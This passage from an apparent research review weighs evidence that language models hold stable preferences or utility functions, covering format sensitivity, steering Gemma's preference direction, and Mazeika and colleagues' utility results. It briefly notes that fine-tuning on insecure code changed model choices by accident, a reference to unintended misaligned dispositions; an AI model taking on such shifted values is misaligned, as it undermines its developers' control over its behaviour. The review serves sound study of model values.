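There is good evidence that post-trained models make stable choices when the question format stays the same. The evidence is weaker when the format changes, and Khan and colleagues' warning applies to those cases. Fine-tuning can change these choices on purpose, as with the simulated assembly, or by accident, as with insecure code.

There is also evidence that internal states cause a model's choices, but only from a few models. Gemma's preference direction is the clearest example. The researchers used it to change which tasks Gemma chose without changing the text, which is hard to explain as imitation of sentences about preferences. The effect did not replicate in Qwen, so we can't assume that every assistant works this way.

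A utility function is a useful summary of many of these choices. To be more than that, it would have to reflect values that the model represents and uses to plan, including by taking steps it wouldn't otherwise choose. Mazeika and colleagues found some signs of this in simple artificial scenarios, where larger models gave higher utilities to situations likely to lead to better ones. But rating a situation highly is much easier than pursuing it through a long series of actions. A single prompt can also reverse the ranking, so "the model's utility function" is best understood as describing one character in one kind of situation.
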